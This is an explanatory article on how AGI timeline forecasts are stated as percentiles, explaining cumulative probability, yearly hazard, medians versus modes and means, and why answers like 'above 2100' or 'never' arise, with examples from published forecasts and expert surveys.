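# Percentile forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and why some forecasters put probability after 2100

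## What an AI timeline forecast says

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a certain level of ability. The level that gets the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. AI researchers, heads of companies and specialist forecasters have published such timelines, many of which give the years by which AGI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. The 90% year can be very far off, and some forecasters write "above 2100" or "never" instead of naming one, even when they give AGI a fair chance of arriving within a few years.

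That last answer usually means something much weaker than "AGI is a century away", though a newcomer may read it that way. Explaining why requires a few terms from probability.

### Why the answer is more than one year

News reports often give a timeline as a single date. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now puts AGI at 2028 or 2029. It gives no probability for those years, though someone planning a career or a law would want one. Hassabis might think AGI is nearly certain by 2029, or about as likely as not, or he might only think 2028 and 2029 are more likely than any other years.

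Nobody has good enough evidence to name the year AGI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable, because anyone who insists on one has to assume that the others almost certainly see less clearly. Even people known for early dates are unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Ord took Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and split it by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms combined.

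In a timeline forecast, the forecaster divides 100 percentage points of probability among future dates, and may reserve some for the possibility that AGI never arrives.

The forecaster also has to define precisely what event would count as arrival, which is called the milestone. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues use a milestone they call Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's 50% date for it is mid-2028, earlier than his date for expert-level AI. The choice of milestone can move a date by decades. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave 2042 as the 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak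 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

A forecast can't be checked unless it defines the milestone it predicts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The Korean commentator Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone is supposed to score the prediction a year later.

### An invented forecaster

Real forecasts have awkward dates and missing values, so a simple made-up one is useful. Imagine someone who, at the end of 2026, gives these chances:

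| By the end of | AGI has arrived | AGI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | 90% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2100 | 80% | 20% |

The middle column gives cumulative probabilities, each the chance that the milestone has happened by a given date. The 50% for 2040 therefore includes the 10% for 2029. A cumulative probability can't fall from one date to a later one, because whatever has arrived by 2029 has also arrived by 2040.

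A percentile gives the same information in reverse, as the date by which AGI has a given probability of arriving. This person's 10th percentile is the end of 2029, the 50th is the end of 2040 and the 80th is the end of 2100. Estimating the percentiles in between requires an assumption about how the probability rises from one stated point to the next. If it rises in a straight line, the 25th percentile is in early 2034 and the 75th is at the end of 2090. Some sources give the 25% date instead of the 10% date. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

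Low percentiles correspond to early dates, though writers sometimes count from the latest date instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) describes the scenario as roughly "80th percentile fast", meaning faster than 80% of the possibilities, which puts it at about the 20th percentile by date.

The invented forecaster's 90th percentile must fall after 2100, if it exists, because the cumulative probability is only 80% at the end of 2100, the last date with a number. How much later it falls depends on beliefs that the forecaster hasn't stated. If the chance of AGI arriving in any one year stays at its average for 2041 to 2100, the 90th percentile falls around 2146. If the forecaster gives a 15% probability to AGI never being built, the cumulative probability levels off at 85% and there is no 90th percentile. Anyone working from the three numbers given can only write "above 2100",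 which leaves open how the last 20 points divide between AGI arriving after 2100 and never arriving.

Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed a set of influential timelines, with figures mostly from 2022. One is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computing power needed for human-level AI by analogy with brains and evolution. Its estimated probability reaches 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and only 78% by 2100, so Epoch AI lists its 90% date as ">2100". Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI whose forecast is also in the review, put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds "this century". Epoch AI lists his 90% date as 2241, but its staff got that year by fitting a curve through his two estimates, and they warn that the curve will miss important aspects of his beliefs.

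The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on each side. For the invented forecaster, it starts at the end of 2029 and ends after 2100. The 80% in the table is instead the total probability of AGI up to 2100. It includes the 10% before 2030, so the probability for 2030 to 2100 is only 70%. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now, with a 50% date of 2038, so his 90th percentile is also past 2100. Kokotajlo's interval, in the forecast that Ord discusses, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

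### Probability per year, and the chance in a given year

A cumulative probability is the total chance that AGI arrives by a given date. The density, which is the probability per year around a date, shows how that chance is spread over time. The invented forecaster puts 40 percentage points on the eleven years from 2030 through 2040, or about 3.6 points a year, and 30 points on the sixty years from 2041 through 2100, or half a point a year. On a graph of the density, the first period is a hump and the second is a long, low tail.

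The yearly chance, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year *if it has not arrived before*. It is easy to confuse with the density. For example, the density of human deaths at age 105 is tiny because few people live that long, but anyone alive at 105 has a high chance of dying within the year.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* describes a conditional forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. He estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by 2020. Spread evenly over those sixteen years, that is about a 0.5% chance per year.

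The same arithmetic applies to the invented forecaster, whose probability of "no AGI yet" drops from 90% at the end of 2029 to 50% at the end of 2040. A constant 5.2% chance each year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already, produces that drop, since 0.9 × 0.948¹¹ ≈ 0.5. The further drop to 20% by the end of 2100 takes a yearly chance of only 1.5%, since 0.5 × 0.985⁶⁰ ≈ 0.2.

If this person had kept the yearly chance at 5.2% after 2040, the 90th percentile would fall in early 2071, and the chance of AGI arriving after 2100 would be only about 2%. The answer of "above 2100" therefore depends on the yearly chance going down. That can be sensible. If 2040 comes without AGI, the easy routes have probably failed or something is holding the work back, so the forecaster should give each further year a lower chance. A forecaster with a later median may not need to assume a decline. A steady 2% a year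 from the start of 2027 puts the median in 2061 and leaves about a 22% chance that AGI arrives after 2100.

### Median, mode and mean

When a forecaster does give one year, it could be any of several different things.

The median is the 50th percentile, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. For the invented forecaster, it is the end of 2040. The mode is the single most likely year, the peak of the density. The two differ because the distribution is lopsided, since AGI can't arrive earlier than now but can arrive arbitrarily late. In the forecast that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's mode is 2028 and his median is 2030. He gives only a 27% chance of arrival by the peak year, so he can consistently call 2028 the most likely year and still think AGI probably won't arrive by then.

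Press coverage has already confused a forecast's mode with other statistics. *AI 2027* kept its title year partly because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode when the scenario came out, although his median had moved to 2028. Some months later, several newspapers reported that he had delayed his forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected that the newspapers had compared his old mode with new figures of a different kind, which in the Washington Post's case was his new median. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a real delay but a smaller one than the newspapers reported. By April 2026 he had moved it about a year and a half earlier.

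The mean is the ordinary average. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2110. The median is 2040, but the mean is 2060 because the late date pulls it up. The same thing happens when researchers average different people's answers. In 2012 and 2013, for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines able to do most human professions. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. They explain that the mean was later because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but couldn't pick one much earlier than the rest.

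Koby Lewis (2026), in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, points out that any probability of AGI never arriving makes the mean arrival date infinite or undefined. Averaging only over the cases in which AGI does arrive avoids this, but the result doesn't show how likely those cases are. Percentiles handle "never" better, since a forecaster can put 20% on it and still have a median date. Lewis guesses that most people who say "two years" mean the median, though one commenter replied that they usually think of the mode.

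### Two people with the same median

The median is the date with half the probability on either side, so its weakness is that it doesn't show how far the later half extends.

Two people can both have a median of the end of 2040 while one leaves 1% for dates after 2100 (including never) and the other leaves 30%. If 2041 began without AGI, the first would still be 98% sure that it would arrive by the end of 2100, because 49 of the remaining 50 percentage points fall before 2101. The second would put the chance at 40%, or 20 points out of 50. Quoting only the median would make their forecasts look the same.

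Epoch AI's review includes two forecasts with similar medians but very different 90th percentiles. Cotra's personal forecast had a median of 2040, and the Metaculus crowd's had a median of 2039. The probability of arrival by 2100 was 97% in Cotra's forecast and 83% in the Metaculus one. Their 90th percentiles, 2077 and 2193, are more than a century apart, though the exact size of that gap is somewhat uncertain because Epoch AI filled in missing values from fitted curves.

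### Why so many forecasts stop at 2100

Many questionnaires about AGI stop at 2100, though nothing about AI singles out that year. It is a round number and roughly the end of the century, and Karnofsky phrased his forecast as "this century". It also lies outside most respondents' lives, since a person aged 30 at the end of 2026 would be 104 by then. It is hard to know whether either fact influenced the people who write the questionnaires. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Superforecasters, people with very good records on political questions, answered 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%. The remaining quarter has no date attached because the question didn't ask about any later year.

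Another question in the same tournament asked for the year itself and, unlike the earlier one, allowed answers after 2100. The superforecasters' central answer for advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

Other questionnaires accept answers well after 2100. Müller and Bostrom's ran to the year 5000 and included a box for "never". *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered 2125, 2150, 2200, 2300, "later" and "never" after 2100. Some forecasters name a specific year after 2100. Samotsvety (2023), a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, published average dates of 2026, 2041 and 2164 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI. The standard deviation of the members' dates was 9 years at 50% and 80 years at 90%, so 2164 is a much less precise figure than 2041, although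 the table lists both as plain years.

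## How individual forecasters build and state their percentiles

Some forecasters think through the ways AGI might arrive, guess how likely each one is, and add up the guesses. Others build a mathematical model of AI progress, have a computer run it thousands of times, and correct the results by hand. Both methods involve a lot of guesswork, especially for late dates.

### Judgement entered in bins

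In August 2020, users of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, posted their AGI timelines in a shared thread. They used Elicit, a tool made by the research organisation Ought. Each user chose several intervals of years and entered the probability that AGI would arrive in each one. Elicit drew the resulting curve and calculated its percentiles. The dates ran from the start of 2021 to the start of 2100, and a single category covered both later arrival and "never".

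Ethan Perez, one of the participants, explained his numbers in unusual detail. He first considered the case in which scaling up and combining existing techniques would be enough to reach AGI. That required building a language model with human-level ability, then adding vision, then adding the ability to act in the world. He gave these steps chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, for a 1/4 chance of completing all three. He also guessed how long each step would take, and adding these times gave a range of 2024 to 2037 with a median of 2029.

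Perez gave the other 75% to the case in which AGI needs several fundamental breakthroughs. He thought breakthroughs were too hard to predict to favour any particular decade, so he spread 60 percentage points evenly over the years up to 2100, about 0.75 points a year, and put the last 15 points after 2100. That put his probability of AGI by 2100 at 85%, so his 90th percentile was "above 2100".

Those last 15 points were three rough guesses of 5% each. The first was for nobody finding the right insights by 2100, and the second was for having the insights but not enough computing power. The third covered projects running late, unknown problems, and the fact that some top researchers thought AGI was very far off. Perez had originally put 5% after 2100, but raised it to 15% after feedback from another researcher, Adam Gleave. With the original 5%, his 90th percentile would have been in the mid-2090s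 rather than above 2100.

The tool also affected the result. Calculating the median by hand from Perez's description gives about 2054, but the curve he saved had a median of 2046. He later noticed that Elicit's smoothing had tapered the late part of his curve, which he had meant to be flat. This probably accounts for much of the difference.

Ben Pace, who helped set up the thread, began with 30% on humanity reaching a stable state in which nobody could build AGI alone, so that people could take as long as they needed to make it safe. Another user called this wildly optimistic. Pace also realised he had accidentally put some of this probability between 2080 and 2100 instead of after 2100. His second attempt put 20% in the first 15 years, 55% from 2035 to 2070 and 10% from 2070 to 2100, which he said was there to fill out those years. The remaining 15%, after 2100, now also covered the collapse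 of civilisation.

One of the organisers collected the participants' reasons in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*. For dates up to 2060, people mostly asked whether current methods would work or a new approach was needed. For "after 2100, or never", some reasons were about difficulty, such as the insights being hard to find or computers being too weak. Others were about people choosing not to build AGI, or building narrower tools instead, or a catastrophe making it impossible. Participants used this late bin for every way their main scenario could fail, and usually gave it a round-number probability.

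The probability placed after 2100 also included forecasts that AGI would never arrive. Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models, thought ordinary computers could never reach AGI as he defined it. He saw one real chance, from quantum computers in about 2035 to 2037, and none after that. A friend told him that the rest of his probability belonged after 2100, so he moved it there. The finished graph did not distinguish his forecast of "never" from a forecast that AGI would arrive in, say, 2150.

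Another participant asked Daniel Kokotajlo whether his curve showed his own reasoning or his final view after considering other people's disagreement. Kokotajlo said it was his final view, though he had changed it little. A graph of his own reasoning would have had a higher peak and a bit less probability on "never" and on dates more than 20 years away. In his final forecast, he put 15% probability after 2100, even though his median was in the mid-2030s.

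### What the 14 forecasts added up to

The organisers combined the 14 forecasts by averaging the curves, weighting each one by the votes its comment received. The combined forecast had a median of 20 June 2047 and a most likely date of 2 November 2033. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100. A later commenter estimated that about one fifth of the combined forecast's probability fell after 2100, so its 90th percentile was "above 2100".

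The combined forecast can have a 90th percentile after 2100 even if most participants' own 90th percentiles are earlier. Suppose nine people each put 8% after 2100, a tenth puts 80% there, and all ten have equal weight. The average is about 15%, so the combined 90th percentile is after 2100, although nine of the ten people would name an earlier year. In the real thread, one participant similarly put more than three quarters of his probability on "after 2100" or "never", mostly because he expected humanity to go extinct or the simulation we live in to stop.

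The exact date in June 2047 shouldn't be taken seriously. Forum votes show which comments readers liked, which may have little to do with accuracy. The participants also weren't all forecasting the same thing. Dettmers required an AI that makes no "silly" mistakes, while another user, datscilly, borrowed criteria from Metaculus that included passing a strong Turing test. Rohin Shah forecast transformative AI instead. For this reason, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* presents the combined figures mostly as a curiosity, though the organiser thought the vague question had usefully shown where people's definitions differed. One commenter replied that the numbers weren't meaningful at all.

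### Three dates instead of a full curve

Alex Irpan inspired the thread when he updated his 2015 forecast in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). He gave three percentiles and no bins for when AI would do almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. He updated the forecast again in 2024, according to Best of AI's summary of that post, *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up (Again)* (2024).

| Irpan's forecast from | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
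|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

The 10% date moved 17 years earlier, while the 90% date stayed the same. A forecaster can easily revise the early dates after seeing an impressive new system, but it's less obvious how that system should change a forecast for 2070.

Three numbers are still enough to check a forecast for oddities. Readers noticed that the 2015 version of Irpan's forecast put 40 percentage points on the five years from 2045 to 2050. The 2020 version put 10% on the first 15 years and 40% on the next ten, so the yearly chance of AGI arriving, if it hasn't already, jumps from about 0.7% to nearly 6% in 2035. It then stays at about 6% until 2070. If it stayed there until 2100, only 1.5% would be left for later dates. Perez gave those dates ten times as much because he reserved probability for obstacles that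 might last all century, which Irpan's three dates don't do.

The definition of the milestone can also make a forecast later. A reader of Irpan's 2020 post suggested measuring "95% of economically valuable work" in money, so that spending on computing would have to be about 20 times all wages. The reader added that this might never happen, even with strongly superhuman AI, because it depends on how the economy divides the gains. Someone using that definition could reasonably answer "never" while expecting superhuman AI soon.

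### Simulation followed by adjustment

The AI Futures Project published a much more elaborate forecast with *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with forecasters from the company FutureSearch to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does any coding task involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human research engineer with 5% of its computing budget. The forecast assumed no major catastrophe, government slowdown or serious supply disruption.

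The simpler of their two models starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a given reliability. In early 2025 the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was about 15 minutes. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need an 80% time horizon of 10 working years on an extended version of METR's tests.

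Ten working years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so growing from 15 minutes to that length takes a little over 16 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate for one doubling was 4.5 months, which puts the last doubling about six years after March 2025. They reached mid-2031 by adding four months for making the system fast and cheap enough and subtracting about one because companies have better systems internally than the public does.

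That calculation assumes a constant doubling time, which Lifland gave only a 45% chance. He gave another 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which would move the date to mid-2028. The remaining 10% chance is that each doubling takes 10% longer, which would move the date to 2039. All three dates leave out AI speeding up AI research, which the full model includes and which makes arrival earlier.

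The other inputs are uncertain too. Lifland's 80% interval for the required time horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. A simulation picks a random value for every input, with likely values picked more often, and calculates an arrival date from them. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the dates. With 5,000 runs, the 500th earliest date is the 10th percentile, the 2,500th is the median and the 4,500th is the 90th percentile.

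Late dates come from runs in which several inputs push the date back at once. If the required time horizon is 1,200 years, the first doubling takes nine months and each later doubling takes longer, the same calculation gives a date in the 2080s. Such runs are rare, but they determine the upper percentiles. Nobody has data on whether a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of one month or 1,200 years.

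The second model first forecasts when AI will reach about the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for the remaining gaps between the test and a real job, such as the need to work in huge codebases or without automatic feedback. Lifland's central guesses for these gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Most of his ranges extend much further above his central guess than below it. For the gap in cost and speed, his central guess was 6.9 months and his 80% interval was 1 to 48 months. The simulation also assumes the gaps are correlated, so if one is large, the others probably are too. This produces more very late dates than independent gaps would.

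Lifland and Jurkovic then each made an all-things-considered forecast, a final judgement that also allows for factors missing from the models. The table below shows each median followed by its 80% interval.

| April 2025 forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
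| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's final median, 2030, is two or three years later than his models' medians. He later explained that he had allowed for the models being confused or missing important factors, and had given some weight to other methods that mostly pointed to later dates. He did not use a formula to make this adjustment. The AI Futures Project has continued to adjust its results by judgment. Lifland raised a 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085 by hand in *AI Futures Model* (2025), and each author chose weights for three versions of the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

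### From "2050" to "after 2050"

The upper end of Lifland's final forecast was originally 2050. Four days after publication, it was changed to "after 2050", and a note in the table records the edit.

The original figure meant that he gave a superhuman coder a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The new one means only that he puts that chance below 90% and, like "above 2100", gives no date for the 90th percentile. His median stayed at 2030, so the edit implies nothing about whether he expected a superhuman coder soon. It also implies nothing about how likely he thought arrival after 2100 was, since a forecaster can have a 90th percentile after 2050 and still be 99% sure of arrival this century.

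A month later, Lifland revised both models in response to criticism and published specific years for the upper ends. The 90th percentile of the benchmarks-and-gaps model went from "after 2050" to 2095. In the time-horizon model, the median moved 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029, but the 90th percentile moved 13 years later, from 2039 to 2052.

### What the newspapers compared

The press mix-up of January 2026 involved a third statistic, besides the mode and the median. On the AI Futures Project's website, anyone could run the project's new model with every input set to its median value. This gives a single arrival date, much like the mid-2031 calculation above, and that date can differ noticeably from the median of thousands of simulated dates. The project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared this date with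 the old most likely year. The articles also implied that the date was Kokotajlo's view, although the website used Lifland's inputs by default at the time.

In their April 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that 2027 was one of the most likely years in all their models, and Lifland's final median was 2030. He held both views at once, but a reporter who took 2027 as his old forecast and 2030 as his new one would conclude that he had pushed the date back by three years.

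The AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. In the comments on the project's correction, Lifland reported that it had written to the publications, but only one replied, and that one denied any error in its article.

Some readers blamed the scenario's title instead. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* found it "a bit disingenuous" to set a scenario in the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. A co-author replied that this was fine as long as the year wasn't too far from the middle of the distribution and the authors were open about it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland said that the scenario's pace had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that the whole team saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year. The explanation is reasonable, but a year in a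 title looks like a prediction, and most people who saw the title won't have read the explanation.

### Several percentiles from one person

Other forecasters state several percentiles without publishing a model. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, siding with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. In his most likely scenario, this level of AI arrives in 2031.

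Alexander doesn't give a 90th percentile, and one can't be calculated from his other numbers. His main reason for dates after 2045 is that he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and there is no reason for that kind of doubt to shrink by a steady 6% a year, the rate implied by his 2034 and 2045 dates. If it did, his 90th percentile would be around 2060.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives an 80% interval and about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. He used the 1 in 5 figure to decide whether to write another book, since he thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect. A 20% chance of being too late still left the project with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. His 90th percentile, in the 2120s, hardly matters for that decision.

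A commenter on Ord's essay looked up the AI Futures Project's 80% intervals for when superintelligence will arrive, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's interval ran from 2028 to 2165 and Kokotajlo's from 2027 to 2195, so both 90th percentiles were well after 2100.

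## What the answers "above 2100" and "never" mean

Lifland's 90% date for superintelligence is 2165 and Kokotajlo's is 2195. On a questionnaire whose last option was "above 2100", both would have ticked that option, and so would someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible.

### Four beliefs behind one answer

Some people who answer "above 2100" have a specific year in mind. Samotsvety's average 90% date for AGI was 2164, and a scale that ended in 2100 would not have shown that year.

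Other forecasters know only that they are less than 90% sure AGI will arrive by 2100, the end of the scale. Ethan Perez put 15% after 2100 for reasons such as missing insights or too little computing power. Those reasons give him no basis for choosing 2150 over 2300 as the date by which he is 90% sure of AGI, so he would have had to make one up.

Tim Dettmers thought the only chance for AGI was in the 2030s, so he would have had no later date to enter even if the scale had extended to the year 3000.

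Some people refuse to give a forecast. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, was a keynote speaker at one of the conferences whose participants Müller and Bostrom surveyed. He wouldn't fill in their form, calling it biased and a waste of time. He may well have thought that human-level AI would never exist, but in his reply he criticised talk of *imminent* superintelligence and gave no probability. Counting him as "never" would mean inventing a forecast for him, but leaving him out makes the sample less sceptical.

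Only 170 of the 549 people invited to that survey answered, so non-response could have skewed the results a lot. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of the others at random, pressed them by email and got three more responses. Two came from highly cited AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than their group typically did. The third came from a participant in the conference where Dreyfus had spoken, who gave a 90% date in the 2240s, compared with a median of 2080 for that group. Three responses are too few to show whether the people who didn't answer were more sceptical.

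### Adding a probability of never

A short formula separates "late" from "never". Let *n* be the probability that AGI never arrives, and let G(t) be the probability that it has arrived by date t *if it ever arrives at all*. The cumulative probability is then

F(t) = (1 − n) · G(t)

G(t), the probability that AGI arrives by time t given that it arrives at some point, rises towards 100%. F(t), the probability without that condition, can't exceed 1 − *n*, where *n* is the probability that AGI never arrives. If *n* is 15%, F(t) can't exceed 85%, so no percentile above the 85th has a date.

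If a percentile *p* exists, its date is the t at which F(t) = p, which gives G(t) = p/(1 − n). With *n* at 5%, the 90th percentile is the date at which G(t) reaches 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. With *n* at 15%, G(t) would have to reach 0.90/0.85, or 106%, which is impossible.

The formula also shows why any nonzero probability *n* that AGI never arrives makes the average wait infinite. Counting in whole years, the average wait is the sum, over all future years, of the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived. That probability is always at least *n*. Even if *n* is only 1%, each year adds at least 0.01 years to the average wait, so the total over infinitely many years is infinite.

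The invented forecaster from the first section had 20 percentage points of probability left at the end of 2100. Two people could share that forecast up to 2100 but have different values of *n*, one 5% and the other 15%.

The first person puts 15 points on arrival after 2100, and the 90th percentile is the date by which ten of those points are counted. Estimating that date requires an assumption about how the 15 points are spread over time. The points this person has left for later arrival fall from 45 at the end of 2040 to 15 at the end of 2100, so they drop to a third in 60 years. If they drop to a third again over the next 60 years, the 90th percentile falls at the end of 2160, when five are left.

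The second person gives only a 5% chance of arrival after 2100, which isn't enough to bring their total probability of arrival to 90%. On a form that stops at 2100, both people answer "above 2100".

The same assumption about shrinking points gives a date for other values of *n*:

| Probability of never | 90th percentile |
|---|---|
| 0% | around 2146 |
| 5% | end of 2160 |
| 9% | around 2210 |
| 10% or more | none |

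Raising the probability that AGI never arrives from 9% to 10% changes the 90% date from the 2210s or earlier to "never". Few people can tell whether their own probability is 9% or 10%, so whether a forecaster wrote "2210" or "never" for the 90% date means little.

The two people's disagreement would be much more visible if AGI hadn't arrived by the start of 2101. The first would still give it a 75% chance of arriving one day, because 15 of the remaining 20 percentage points are for later arrival. The second would give it 25%. If AGI hasn't arrived by date t, the probability of never rises to n/(1 − F(t)), where n is the original probability of never and F(t) is the original probability of arrival by t. For the second person, it rises from 15% today to 30% at the end of 2040 and 75% at the end of 2100, even though the original forecast hasn't been revised.

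A forecaster who names a year for the 90th percentile has put at most 10% on "never". In December 2025, for example, Lifland's dates for an Automated Coder were mid-2027 for 10%, mid-2032 for 50% and 2085 for 90%, according to the AI Futures Project. His 90% date is more than 50 years after his median, but it still implies a probability of at most 10% for "never". This reasoning fails if the year comes from a fitted curve that assigned no probability to "never".

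### The people who ticked "never"

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines being able to do most human professions. For each probability, respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year. Müller and Bostrom told them to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so "never" wasn't supposed to cover nuclear war or anything similar.

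A person who ticked the box for the 10% date put the chance of such a machine ever existing at below 10%, while a person who ticked it for the 90% date put that chance only at below 90%.

| Chance that it exists | Median year given | People who ticked "never" | What the tick implies about *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 (1.2%) | above 90% |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 (4.1%) | above 50% |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 (16.5%) | above 10% |

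The 16.5% of experts who ticked "never" for the 90% date were therefore less than 90% sure that human-level AI would ever exist. Even someone who was 85% sure had to tick "never", so it would be wrong to report that all of them thought it would never exist. If people answered consistently, 21 of these 28 experts gave a year for the 50% date, and only seven thought human-level AI would probably never exist.

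Müller and Bostrom left all the "never" answers out of their medians and means, which makes a real difference to the 90% date. "Never" is later than any year, so the 28 "never" answers belong at the end of the list of 170, and the median falls between the 85th and 86th answers. If the other 142 people all named a year, that is about 60% of the way through their years, sorted from earliest to latest, while the published median of 2075 is 50% of the way through. Including the "never" answers would therefore probably make the median somewhat later than 2075, but the published tables don't give the year.

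For the 50% date, the same correction moves the median only to about the 52nd percentile of the named years, and for the 10% date it changes almost nothing. According to the paper's summary, the experts expect human-level AI with 90% probability by 2075. More accurately, 2075 is the median answer among those who thought the probability would ever reach 90%.

The means are harder to defend. The mean 90% date was 2183, with a standard deviation of 396 years. Among the 26 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence who took part, the median was 2093 and the mean was 2292. In a group that small, a single answer of "5000" moves the mean more than a century later. An answer of "never" expresses even more doubt, but it had no effect on the mean because Müller and Bostrom had removed it. If they had included it, there would be no finite mean.

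Answers to another of their questions suggest that people don't always tick such boxes very carefully. It asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". At most seven of them could have ticked "never" for the 50% date. The rest either left that date blank or gave a year by which they thought human-level AI was as likely as not, despite having just answered that no method would ever contribute to it. They may have read the question about research approaches differently from how Müller and Bostrom meant it.

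"Never" was a far more popular answer at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. All the living participants of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that helped found the field attended. The organisers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". A combined option, "more than 50 years, or never", would have received 100 votes and hidden this even split.

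The 41% who voted "never" at Dartmouth aren't comparable with Müller and Bostrom's 16.5%. The Dartmouth audience gave no probabilities, so a vote for "never" was presumably a best guess. The nearest equivalent in the later survey is the 4.1% who answered "never" for the 50% date. That is still a tenfold difference, but the surveys had different audiences and milestones. The Dartmouth milestone was simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which might include emotion or consciousness. A machine could do most human professions, the later survey's milestone, without simulating all of that.

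### Asking whether before asking when

Survey designers can avoid some of this confusion by asking first whether AGI will arrive and then, assuming it does, when. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, did this in a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

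The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, measured by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

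In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming that agreement happens, the experts' median forecast gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

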